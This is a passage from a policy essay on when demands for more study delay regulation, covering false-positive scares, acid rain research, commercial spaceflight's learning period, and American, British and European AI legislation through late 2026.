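| Avoiding one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

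The other three genuine false positives were the American swine flu vaccination of 1976, limits on irradiating food, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 because officials expected a crop disease to be as destructive as the year before. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them should not prevent precaution where it is warranted.

The review discredits many of the lists that opponents of regulation have used, since nearly a third of the supposed scares were real dangers. But its 4 false positives out of 88 cases are not the rate at which precaution fails. Setting aside the alarms that led to no regulation, the trade-offs and the cases where critics looked at only one risk leaves 64 cases, of which 32 are unresolved. The false positive rate among the 64 would be 6 per cent if all the unresolved cases turned out to be real dangers,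 and 56 per cent if none did and governments had regulated them all.

The study's categories also favour its conclusion. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, praised the idea of the study but objected that it labelled highly uncertain risks as "real". According to Cox, it treated the absence of a known safe exposure as evidence of danger, and regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values. The list of real risks does include monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally permit. By contrast, a case could count as a false positive only after strong evidence of safety. Hansen and Tickner themselves note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put just one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" class. They were asking critics of precaution to meet a standard of proof close to the one tobacco companies set for doctors.

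They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published their criteria so that others could try. Any such review will also miss false positives, because after a ban few people are exposed to the product and nobody earns money from it, so hardly anyone has a reason to pay for the studies that would clear it. Saccharin stayed on sale under a warning label, which helps explain why scientists later discovered that the way it causes bladder cancer in rats does not apply to people.

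Swine flu is the most instructive of the four because waiting would have been right. After an outbreak among soldiers in New Jersey, in which one man died, President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One member of the expert committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The head of the Center for Disease Control reasonably worried that distribution would then take too long, and the committee never properly discussed the idea. The epidemic never came, and about 40 million people had been vaccinated before officials linked the vaccine to a paralysing nerve disease, with 107 reported cases and six deaths by mid-December. Hansen and Tickner write that more research could not have prevented any of the four mistakes, but a stockpile would have let the government learn more before it vaccinated anyone.

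### An honest sceptic and a campaign

In the late 1950s Ronald Fisher, the most eminent statistician of his time, also said that nobody had proved that smoking causes lung cancer. He suggested that some people might inherit both a taste for tobacco and a susceptibility to the disease. Fisher smoked a pipe and was a paid consultant to the British tobacco manufacturers. His motives may have been mixed, but that did not make his argument false, and scientists could test it regardless of his motives.

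In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues did so. Suppose that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *k*, that a fraction *p*₁ of smokers and *p*₀ of non-smokers carry it, and that smoking itself is harmless. The risk among smokers divided by the risk among non-smokers is then

(1 + *p*₁(*k* − 1)) / (1 + *p*₀(*k* − 1)).

This ratio cannot exceed *p*₁/*p*₀, however large *k* is. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so to explain this, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers carried it, at least 90% of smokers would have to. Nobody had found an inherited difference anywhere near that large. Fisher was wrong, but his objection led to a better argument for the link, and statisticians still use the method.

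A regulator can judge an argument without judging the person who makes it. If a company's scientist says that a study's comparison group was badly chosen, for example, she can check. But she has to rely on his testimony if he says that the company's own tests found nothing, so it matters who paid for the tests and who decided which results to publish. Similar caution applies to campaigners. Lawyers preparing to sue vaccine manufacturers had paid Andrew Wakefield before he published his 1998 study of 12 children, which suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Large studies found no such link.

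Regulators rarely see private memos in time. Most of the tobacco papers emerged in the 1990s, forty years after the Frank Statement. But some differences between a sceptic and a campaign are visible during the dispute. Fisher published a specific alternative that evidence could refute, whereas TIRC never said what evidence would be enough. An organised campaign may also try to stop others from hearing the evidence. In January 1982 representatives of Schering-Plough, which made children's aspirin, threatened the American Academy of Pediatrics with a lawsuit three hours before its newsletter was due to print a warning about Reye's syndrome. The following year, according to the Los Angeles Times, a group of paediatricians paid by the industry had a lawyer write to broadcasters asking them not to air the FDA's announcements.

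Such conduct is a better guide than the wording of a demand, though it can still mislead. The European Environment Agency points out that sponsoring and attacking research is expensive, so corporate campaigns will dominate the known examples even if other groups would do the same if they had the money. A company may also behave badly for years and still respond to evidence. Schering-Plough, for example, was among the firms that promptly added warnings in January 1985, when the new study had produced only preliminary results.

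## Committees and research programmes

A company can only ask for more study, but a government can order it by appointing a committee or paying for a research programme. This is often sensible. The seven experts who investigated leaded petrol in 1925 collected evidence that officials did not have. A committee that includes both supporters and opponents of a rule may find a version that both can accept. Its report can also help a minister defend an unpopular decision.

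A committee can also take the place of a decision. While it sits, the default continues, and ministers can put off critics by saying that they must not prejudge its findings. When it reports, usually no one has to respond. The petrol committee's request for further studies, for example, was neglected.

### Why governments appoint commissions

Research partly supports the common suspicion that politicians appoint commissions to make a problem go away. The political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan found in 2010 that when British ministers came under pressure to hold a public inquiry, their choice depended largely on short-term considerations of blame, including how much press coverage the issue was getting and how popular the government was. Amy Zegart, who studies American intelligence agencies, argued in 2004 that presidents also use commissions to win support for something they already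 want, to get facts or ideas their own officials can't supply, and to bring rival factions to a compromise.

The share of recommendations that governments adopt varies widely. Zegart counted 340 recommendations about intelligence agencies from twelve commissions and study groups between 1991 and 2001. The government had fully carried out 35 and done nothing about 268. British parliamentary committees seem to do better. Meghan Benton and Meg Russell tracked the recommendations of seven House of Commons committees from 1997 to 2010 and found that the government accepted about 40 per cent and carried out a similar share, including roughly a third of those that called for major changes. Such rates are hard to compare, since a committee can raise its rate by recommending what ministers already plan to do.

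Jordan Tama found that American national security commissions were most likely to lead to reform after a crisis. Politicians then want to act quickly, and a bipartisan report gives them something to adopt. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 reported in July 2004, and by December Congress had reorganised the intelligence agencies along the lines the commission proposed.

### Ten years of research on acid rain

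Coal-burning power plants emit sulphur dioxide, which turns into sulphuric acid in clouds. By the late 1970s scientists had linked this acid to lakes in the north-eastern United States and south-eastern Canada that could no longer support many fish. In June 1980 Congress set up a ten-year research effort, the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program, which cost more than $500 million. Two months later the United States and Canada agreed to negotiate a treaty on what they called an "already serious problem".

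*Acid Deposition*, by Riordan, an EPA scientist who managed part of the programme, explains why the treaty talks failed. Scientists from both countries agreed that pollution had acidified a few hundred American lakes and about a hundred Canadian ones. They disagreed about the thousands of lakes nobody had studied. Early researchers had gone to places with known trouble. The Canadians wanted to extrapolate from the studied lakes and recommend a ceiling of 20 kilograms of sulphate per hectare per year. The Americans objected that soils varied too much and that some Scandinavian lakes were acidic at only 10 kilograms. They proposed estimating how many lakes would be acidic at each of several levels between 10 and 40 kilograms.

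Jeffrey would probably have approved of the American proposal, but the data for such estimates did not exist yet, and the talks broke down in 1982.

Congress was also deadlocked. Members from New England, New York and the upper Midwest wanted to cut emissions, but President Ronald Reagan and members from midwestern states with high-sulphur coal were opposed. The opponents expected the cuts to cost as much as $4 billion a year for up to twenty years. They wanted to "do more research before making a decision", and to see what good an earlier 27 per cent fall in emissions would do.

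According to Riordan, the decision to rely on research rested on three assumptions: that important gaps remained in the science, that applied research could close many of them within the ten years, and that widespread damage was unlikely in the next five to ten years. This is a proper value-of-information argument, and its last assumption is in effect that little of the harm would occur during the study.

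Supporters of controls set conditions for accepting research in place of action. Their opponents had to show why each gap in knowledge mattered to policy. The planned research had to have a reasonable prospect of greatly reducing uncertainty within five to ten years, and the government had to pay for it. The government did fund it, raising the annual budget from $17.4 million in 1983 to $85.6 million in 1987. From 1984 a national survey took statistical samples of lakes and streams, which was the right way to settle the dispute over extrapolation. But the supporters did not require their opponents to state which findings would lead to controls, so the opponents could accept every result and still vote against controls.

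### The interim assessment of 1987

The programme published an interim assessment in September 1987. Its executive summary stressed that current pollution was unlikely to cause an abrupt change in lakes, crops or forests. Scientists complained that the summary differed in substance and tone from the technical chapters, and a dispute followed over whether it had played down the damage.

Part of the difficulty was where to draw the line for an acidic lake. Acidity is measured on the pH scale, where a lower number means more acid and each whole step is a tenfold change. Kulp's *Acid Rain*, a 1990 article by the programme's former research director, reports that lakes below pH 5 make up 2 per cent of the lake area in the Adirondack mountains of New York, the worst-affected region. It also reports that lakes below pH 6 make up 10 per cent, which is roughly the share with poor fish populations.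 A summary that gave only the first figure would be accurate, but it would suggest a problem a fifth of the size. Measuring by area also gives little weight to small lakes.

### The law and the final report

In 1989 the political obstacles weakened. The new president, George H. W. Bush, who had promised to act on acid rain, proposed a bill. Senate majority leader Robert Byrd, from the coal state of West Virginia, was succeeded by George Mitchell of Maine, where people wanted cuts. The Senate passed its version of the Clean Air Act amendments in April 1990, the House passed its own in May, and Bush signed the final law on 15 November. It required power plants to cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by roughly half, and let them trade permits so that the cuts could happen where they were cheapest.

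The programme's researchers presented their main scientific findings at a conference in February 1990, and drafts of their reports circulated while Congress debated. But the final integrated assessment, which was meant to help lawmakers compare policies, came out only in 1991, after Congress had voted.

The elections of 1988 did more to end the deadlock than the research did. Riordan, writing before the law passed, suggested that politicians demand more scientific certainty when the public agrees less about what to do. If he was right, better data on lakes could not have satisfied the midwestern members, whose states would lose mining jobs whatever the survey found. The programme may not have caused much of the delay, since Reagan would probably have opposed controls without it, but it gave him and his allies a respectable reason to wait.

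*Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls*, a 1991 evaluation from Carnegie Mellon University, credited the programme with significant contributions to science but found key gaps in the assessment of costs and benefits, which lawmakers needed most. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program puts the benefits of the acid rain controls at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and the costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Most of the benefit comes from better human health, which the programme had barely studied. Sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that people breathe in hundreds of miles away.

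When the programme expanded in 1983 and 1984, most of the new money went to research on the subjects Congress was arguing about: lakes, forests, emissions and where the acid fell. But in 1984 Congress's own Office of Technology Assessment reported an estimate that sulphates and other particles might be causing about 50,000 early deaths a year in the United States and Canada, with a range that began at zero. Such a wide range was a strong reason to study health first. In 1990 Kulp still described research on the effects of acidic particles on people as "quite limited".

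The health benefits would have justified controls even on pessimistic assumptions. If the law had cost the $4 billion a year its opponents feared, and the lower benefit figure is right, the *C*/*L* threshold would have been 4/59. Ignoring inflation, this means that about a 7 per cent chance of such a benefit would have been enough.

Kulp defended the research, arguing that it had corrected exaggerated fears. In experiments, rain ten times as acidic as the rain then falling in the eastern United States had no significant effect on crop growth. Surveys found that natural causes could explain any regional decline in forests, except possibly that of red spruce on high mountains. Kulp expected no significant increase in the damage over the next fifty years and thought a slower, cheaper clean-up would be acceptable. The programme had kept Congress from acting on a false positive about crops and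 most forests.

His reassurance about lakes was too strong. Congress kept the programme going after 1990 to track the law's results, and the White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health* summarises one of its later reports. Sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 64 per cent between 1990 and 2009, at a cost of about $3 billion a year, more than the Harvard estimate but less than opponents had predicted. Yet many sensitive ecosystems were unlikely to recover fully without further cuts.

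### American task forces on AI

The US Senate's main study of AI began in 2023, when Schumer, then majority leader, held nine closed forums with technology executives and other experts. The report that followed in May 2024 recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that it said little about safeguards, and that bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI and privacy then stalled. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think secrecy contributed, because neither the press nor the public could follow the arguments. That is plausible, but open hearings alone would not have given the bills more Republican votes.

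In February 2024 the House of Representatives set up a bipartisan task force and asked it for a report with policy proposals, which it delivered that December with 89 recommendations. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the chair, Republican Jay Obernolte, and the co-chair, Democrat Ted Lieu, introduced a bill in April 2026 that would combine more than 20 earlier proposals. The task force had finished in ten months, but the bill took another sixteen and was still only a proposal in November 2026. The report's deadline did not prevent this delay because Congress had set no deadline for its own action.

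Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found AI committees in 31 states, of which 18 had published at least one report. The reports discussed benefits more than risks, and their treatment of risks tended to be brief and vague. *Regulating AI* also cites a finding that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. This is evidence against the idea that committees generally replace legislation, but it doesn't show that committees lead to legislation, because a state whose politicians worry about AI is likely to both appoint a committee and pass laws.

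Washington State created its task force in 2024 and required interim reports before a final one by July 2026. Its work contributed to laws on companion chatbots, on the use of AI to approve medical treatment, on disclosure by the police and on child sexual abuse material. In 610 KONA's *Missed opportunities*, the law scholar Kevin Frazier argues that those laws would probably have passed anyway, since other states enacted similar ones. He would have preferred more trials of useful AI, and notes that the two recommendations closest to that aim, on grants and education, produced no new law. Even if he is right about the laws, the task force did not delay them. Legislators passed rules on particular harms while it was still working.

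### Britain's promised bill

The British government consulted on AI regulation in 2023 and decided to rely on existing regulators. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Ministers then planned another consultation, this time on a bill, but repeatedly postponed it. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they were delaying partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. A witness quoted in evidence published by the UK Parliament said that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". This phrase sets no date for action, because by the time a bill passes, the models it was meant to cover will be current and ministers could wait for newer ones.

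Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, argued to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that data protection and equality law already apply to AI, and that governments regulate better when they can name a specific harm (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, transcript, 2026). For example, ministers were seeking powers to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act. He also pointed to the AI Security Institute, which examines some models before release.

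These are reasonable arguments for regulating one harm at a time, but less convincing ones for doing so instead of passing the frontier bill. The institute has no regulatory authority and cannot demand access to a model, as a law firm noted in a commentary on Mondaq. When a committee member suggested that Britain had no general system of prior approval for AI like the one for medicines, Narayan compared AI to the internet and said that most regulators check compliance after release.

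The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September. The report called for "immediate action", and the government had two months to respond. The committee wanted a dedicated AI Bill that would cover developers as well as users, with prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent body to oversee them. Its chair, Alex Sobel, argued in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country had adequate AI laws, while asking for proportionate rules aimed at the greatest risks.

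The data protection regulator was less critical of existing law than some other witnesses. It told the committee that AI's privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The regulator may be right about privacy, but that would not settle who should be responsible for dangers that arise before anyone deploys a model.

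Not all of Britain's inquiries have delayed action. The human rights committee asked for a decision, and ministers acted on chatbots before the committee reported. But after more than three years of official debate, the government had never said what evidence would make it introduce the promised frontier bill.

### Proposals for a new American body

Congress received several proposals for new AI bodies in the autumn of 2026. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) called for a temporary commission of legislators, former officials, developers and outside experts. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), Sunstein, the critic of the precautionary principle, called for a permanent regulator. After Democrats won both houses in November, the Colorado senator Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, suggesting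 a select committee of senators. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee, with members from both houses (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

| Proposal | Power to make rules | Deadline | Action in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baird's commission | None | First report in six months | Independent reviewers inside AI companies, and government safety review |
| Sunstein's agency | Yes, with court review | Risk report within 90 days of its creation | Emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats |
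| Hickenlooper's select committee | None specified | None specified | A plan for regulation from the first day |
| Van Hollen's joint committee | None | None for the committee; 100 days for a basic safety law | Enforceable safeguards "today" |

Unlike the opponents of acid rain controls in 1982, all four authors wanted some action to go ahead without waiting for the study. Baird's commission would consider what government should do, what developers should be responsible for, how to share information, and which foreign agreements are most urgent. Her immediate steps would give the public some protection during those six months if Congress adopted them. But Congress could create only the commission, receive its report and still do nothing.

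Baird's historical examples support setting up a commission after a crisis more than they support expecting it to work in six months. The official inquiry into the 2001 attacks took about twenty months. A private task force at the Markle Foundation, which she ran, produced the quick blueprint, and agencies began using it before the official commission finished. She also praises a 1990s commission for turning the intelligence agencies' attention to terrorism. But that commission's report was among the twelve Zegart counted, and most of the recommendations in those reports were not acted on.

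Sunstein's agency could act on its own critical findings without waiting for another vote. But Congress would first have to create the agency, and the 90 days begin only then. He also suggests that its rules should generally account for costs and benefits, subject to court review. This fits his criticism of precaution, but if a court insisted on precise estimates of a new danger, the agency could have the same trouble OSHA had with benzene. The emergency powers would matter most in such a case. Sunstein calls his design tentative and leaves open whether the agency should license AI companies.

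The argument over committees is partly about who controls the subject. Hickenlooper said he wanted to consolidate the Senate's work, and his letter describes a body that would "complement" existing committees. Republican senator Ted Cruz, who then chaired the Commerce Committee, said taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Two incoming Democratic chairs, Ron Wyden and Bernie Sanders (an independent who sits with the Democrats), did not commit themselves. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* supports a new body, arguing that the danger from AI systems that do AI research is too urgent for the usual process.

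The select committee on climate change that the House created in 2007 is a fairly encouraging precedent. It could hold hearings but not write bills. The energy committee kept its authority, and the House passed a climate bill in 2009, although the Senate never voted on it. A body that can only investigate doesn't have to delay legislation if the committees that write bills keep working. Delay would be more likely if those committees waited for it, or spent the first months of 2027 fighting over its remit.

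Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that he had not said where he stood on a joint committee, and that some incoming House chairs were reportedly lobbying against a select panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Three days later, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that lawmakers had not decided whether to create a new Senate committee and had no clear consensus on what an AI law should contain.

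## Laws that postpone regulation

A *learning period* writes the demand for study before regulation into law by forbidding certain regulation for a time so that experience can accumulate. A government that has only appointed a committee can still make a rule before the committee reports, but a learning period removes that choice. The law usually has an expiry date but does not specify what anyone has to find out by then.

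### The argument for a learning period

Supporters argue that regulators know little about a new technology, so early rules rest on guesses about which dangers matter. A few years of use may show which dangers are real. Early rules can also lock in a design. In 2004 the only private spacecraft to have carried a person was a small rocket plane dropped from beneath another aircraft. A safety code written for it might have been a poor fit for capsules launched on top of rockets, which two of the three American companies that now fly people use.

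Rules also burden small firms more, since much of the cost of complying is the same whatever a firm's size. A safety file that costs $2 million a year to maintain would take 0.2 per cent of revenue at a company with sales of $1 billion and 20 per cent at one with sales of $10 million. Investors may want a postponement written into law, because if a regulator only promises to hold back, her successor might break the promise.

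Legislators can address some of these concerns without prohibiting regulation. They can exempt small firms or ask for *performance-based* rules, which set the result a product must achieve and let the maker choose the design. The concern about guesswork is harder to answer, but it holds only if using the technology would reveal its dangers. A rocket explosion is obvious, but Americans learned little about slow lead poisoning from decades of leaded petrol sales.

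### Commercial spaceflight since 2004

The first private crewed spaceflight took place in June 2004. Later that year, Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air safety regulator, authority over the safety of people aboard private spacecraft, but barred it from using most of that authority for eight years. *Commercial Space Transportation* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes the ban as a way to spare a new industry certain regulatory burdens.

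The law still lets the FAA restrict a design feature or operating practice that has killed or seriously injured someone aboard, or that contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so. FAA's *Human Space Flight* explains that a company must also show in a test flight that its vehicle works before it carries passengers, and must tell them in writing that the government has not certified it as safe. The agency still licenses launches to protect people on the ground. Most of the extra risk therefore falls on people who have knowingly accepted it, which makes this ban easier to defend than a ban on regulating a pollutant would be.

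Congress has moved the expiry date at least seven times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). It moved the original date of 1 October 2012 to 1 October 2015, then to 1 October 2023, and then, through three short extensions, to January, March and May 2024. It next chose 1 January 2025 and then, in December 2024, 1 January 2028. These extensions have lengthened the period from the planned eight years to 23.

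American companies gained experience slowly, making only 15 crewed flights under FAA licences or permits from 2004 to 2020, though the total had reached 51 by May 2025. In 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight, killing one pilot and injuring the other. The accident met the terms of the exception, but the FAA issued no new rules and the accident investigators did not recommend any. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) reports that no tourist or government astronaut had died on a commercial flight by November 2026.

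That record is too short to show how safe the flights are. Of the 51, 36 were suborbital, meaning that the craft came back without circling the Earth, and the 2014 crash makes their disaster rate 2.8 per cent. The other 15 or so reached orbit without a loss, but even if each orbital flight had an 18 per cent chance of disaster, 15 in a row would go well about one time in twenty. NASA requires designs for its own crew programme to have an estimated risk of losing the crew of no more than 1 in 270. Confirming such a figure from flights alone, at 95 per cent confidence, would take about 800 in a row without a loss, or nearly seventy years at the 2023 rate of 12 crewed operations a year. NASA instead estimates the risk by analysing the design, and the FAA could also learn from tests and near misses.

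### What would have ended the ban

In 2015 Congress asked the FAA for "key industry metrics" that might show when the industry and the government were ready for regulation. The agency answered in 2017 with a list of indicators. Several concerned the industry's maturity, such as how many companies were flying, whether insurers would cover them and whether there was evidence of unsafe operations. Others concerned its progress on safety, such as whether companies shared data and had agreed on voluntary standards. The rest concerned the government and included the FAA's expertise and the "status of the learning period". The FAA can't regulate until that period ends, so its status is relevant to the agency's readiness, but it doesn't help Congress decide whether to end the period.

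None of the indicators had a target. The FAA said it had designed them to give Congress "maximum flexibility", and later acknowledged that they lacked specific, measurable metrics. It is often unclear even whether a result supports regulation or delay. Evidence of unsafe flights could mean that the industry needs rules or that it is too immature for them. Slow work on voluntary standards could leave regulators with nothing to build on, but the FAA wrote in 2017 that a successful industry-led framework could reduce the need for government involvement. Companies could therefore cite either slow or fast progress on standards as a reason to keep the ban.

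Congress also wanted an independent assessment, so the FAA hired the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. RAND reported in 2023 that the indicators did not allow a scientifically valid judgement of readiness, and that it had not found that the ban had helped the industry develop standards. It advised Congress to let the ban lapse, give the FAA enough resources, and have work on voluntary standards continue alongside the rules. That September, the FAA told Congress that "both the industry and the agency are ready" for a new safety framework. It suggested that there might be so few standards because, without rules, companies had no required level of performance to write them for.

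The companies disagreed. All the American operators of crewed flights sat on the FAA's industry advisory committee, and they unanimously called the learning period "crucial". The committee said that regulation should wait until flights were routine and frequent, "which could take decades". A SpaceX executive warned that premature rules could freeze the industry at an early stage and slow the development of safer technology. Companies also doubted that the FAA could handle the work. GAO partly supports this doubt, reporting that the agency had not attracted an adequate pool of candidates for four of ten human spaceflight jobs. But Congress could pay for recruitment, and it has less reason to do so while the staff can't write rules.

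In April 2025 another committee of industry representatives and experts, which the FAA had set up to advise on future rules, found no "urgent need for a new safety framework". It asked the agency for a new list of indicators.

The ban has served to stall regulation, whatever its supporters intended. Flights could in principle become routine, which would satisfy the industry's condition, but nobody has said how many flights that would take. Congress could have set a target, such as 100 crewed flights, and required the FAA to start writing rules once companies reached it. Instead, it did not make the end of the ban depend on any finding, and it renewed the ban after both RAND and the regulator had advised against doing so.

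Postponing regulation may still have been good policy. No passenger has died, and three companies have built working spacecraft. The companies might have done as well under light rules, but critics can't point to a passenger whom earlier rules would have saved.

The delay will also last longer than the ban. Before the latest extension, the FAA expected its final rules to take effect around April 2028, three and a half years after its rulemaking committee was due to report. If the agency has to wait until January 2028 to propose anything and then needs the same amount of time, the rules would take effect in mid-2031. A serious accident could lead to rules sooner, but the agency would then have to write them in a hurry.

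### The ten-year bar on state AI laws

In 2024 Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a learning period for AI and cited the spaceflight law as a precedent. He wanted Congress to refrain from creating a general AI regulator or licensing system, and to stop states from passing conflicting laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives took up the part about states in a budget bill that would have barred them for ten years from enforcing most laws restricting AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a compromise would have cut this to five years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

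The main argument for overriding state AI laws was that companies face a "patchwork" of state rules. A developer that sells one model nationwide can't easily make fifty versions, so the strictest state may in effect set the rules for the others. In November 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced that year, of which 131 had become law. In the same analysis, it estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that almost all of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group simply assumed.

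Critics replied that few state bills pass, and that the federal government causes more uncertainty than the states do. An opinion article in Mint, *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*, argued that presidents can reverse executive orders overnight, which makes it hard for businesses to plan. By the trade group's own count, nearly nine in ten of the bills failed, though 131 new laws in a year is still a lot for a small company to track.

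A more serious objection was that Congress offered nothing in place of the state laws. States could still have enforced general laws, such as those against fraud, and Congress could have passed AI rules later, but the bill did not require it to. Under the spaceflight ban, passengers still received warnings, and a licensing system still covered the risk to people on the ground. That ban also concerned volunteers, whereas AI can harm people who never chose to use it, such as job applicants whom a program rejects. If developers keep replacing a model family every six to nine months, ten years would cover 13 to 20 generations.

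The bar would also have meant much less evidence, for ten years, about which AI rules work. Using AI without rules can show what AI does, but governments have to try rules to learn which ones work. Fifty states trying different laws supply some of this evidence, though it is messy because companies may respond to one state's law by changing their products everywhere.

The Trump administration then tried other means. In November 2025 the president demanded "one Federal Standard", and in December he signed an executive order to promote one (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money.

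### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Obernolte, who had chaired the House task force on AI, and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which paired a shorter block on state laws with federal duties for AI developers. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but they could still regulate how people deploy and use AI. Frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire licensed auditors every six months. All frontier-model developers with revenue above $50 million would have to report serious safety incidents. These duties and the block on state laws would expire on the same day unless Congress renewed them.

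The shared expiry date means that both sides lose something if Congress does nothing. Developers face state laws again, and supporters of regulation lose the federal audits. But the space companies gave up nothing each time Congress extended their ban. The draft would also produce evidence, since from January 2028 the government would report to Congress every year on safety incidents and gaps in its powers. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, two reports would have been due well before the expiry date. However, no finding would trigger a new rule, and Congress could renew the block on state laws while letting the federal duties lapse.

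Software industry groups supported the draft, while unions and consumer groups criticised the freeze. Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of them, Lieu, had led the task force with Obernolte. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court to strike down state measures.

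Bullock (2026), a legal researcher who works on AI safety, gives reasons to take that warning seriously in *Congress Should Do Something*. Courts might apply the block to any law that a company can obey only by changing how it trains a model, even if the law claims to regulate the finished product. Some state laws to protect children from chatbots could be blocked for that reason. Bullock called the federal part of the draft the best framework yet proposed, and argued that federal agencies have far more capacity than states to write detailed rules and supervise auditors. But he judged the draft harmful overall, mainly because it would stop states from passing new laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be clearer. If he is right, the block would keep states from acting on the experience that a learning period is supposed to provide.

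The sponsors split the draft into separate bills and introduced the safety part in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. The bill would set federal duties in all three. Bullock had said that trading state rules for federal ones on the same subjects would be "a very reasonable compromise". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no expiry date for the federal duties or the block on state obligations. Without one, the bill would permanently move these subjects to the federal government, so it would not create a learning period.

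The bill limits how long emergency orders can last. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would bear the burden of proof. Congress, by contrast, can keep extending the spaceflight ban without making any finding.

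On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses, Trahan published an outline of a new version in which state laws "more protective" than the federal one would survive. Lau and colleagues report that it would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. This version would no longer postpone state regulation, because states could immediately go further than Congress, but it would give companies less of the uniformity they wanted. Someone would also have to decide which of two laws is more protective, which is easy when one requires incident reports within 72 hours and the other within 15 days, but harder when they require different kinds of audit.

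### Postponed duties in Europe and Colorado

Legislators can also pass a rule and then delay when it takes effect. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers. Companies were to comply by August 2026, or by August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, saying that the technical standards for compliance were late and that some member states had not yet chosen the authorities to enforce the law.

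The Commission wanted the duties to begin a fixed time after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The final amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, fixed these as the starting dates, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This delays the duties by 16 months for most high-risk systems and by a year for the rest.

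The delay is practical, since a company that has to comply before the standards exist can only guess at what will satisfy the regulator. Digital rights groups objected that people would have to wait longer for protections that lawmakers had already agreed on. Fixed dates at least limit that wait. Companies help write the standards, so if the duties began only once the standards were finished, a company that disliked the duties would have a reason to work slowly.

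The laws and proposals also differ in what happens if lawmakers take no further action.

| Measure | What it holds back | What applies meanwhile | If lawmakers do nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceflight ban | Most federal rules on the safety of people aboard | Warnings to passengers, launch licences | The FAA may begin to propose rules |
| 2025 bar on state AI laws | Most state laws restricting AI | General laws | States may enforce AI laws again |
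| June 2026 draft | State laws on AI development | Federal reports and audits | State powers return and federal duties end |
| EU postponement | Duties for high-risk AI | The rest of the AI Act as it takes effect | The duties begin |

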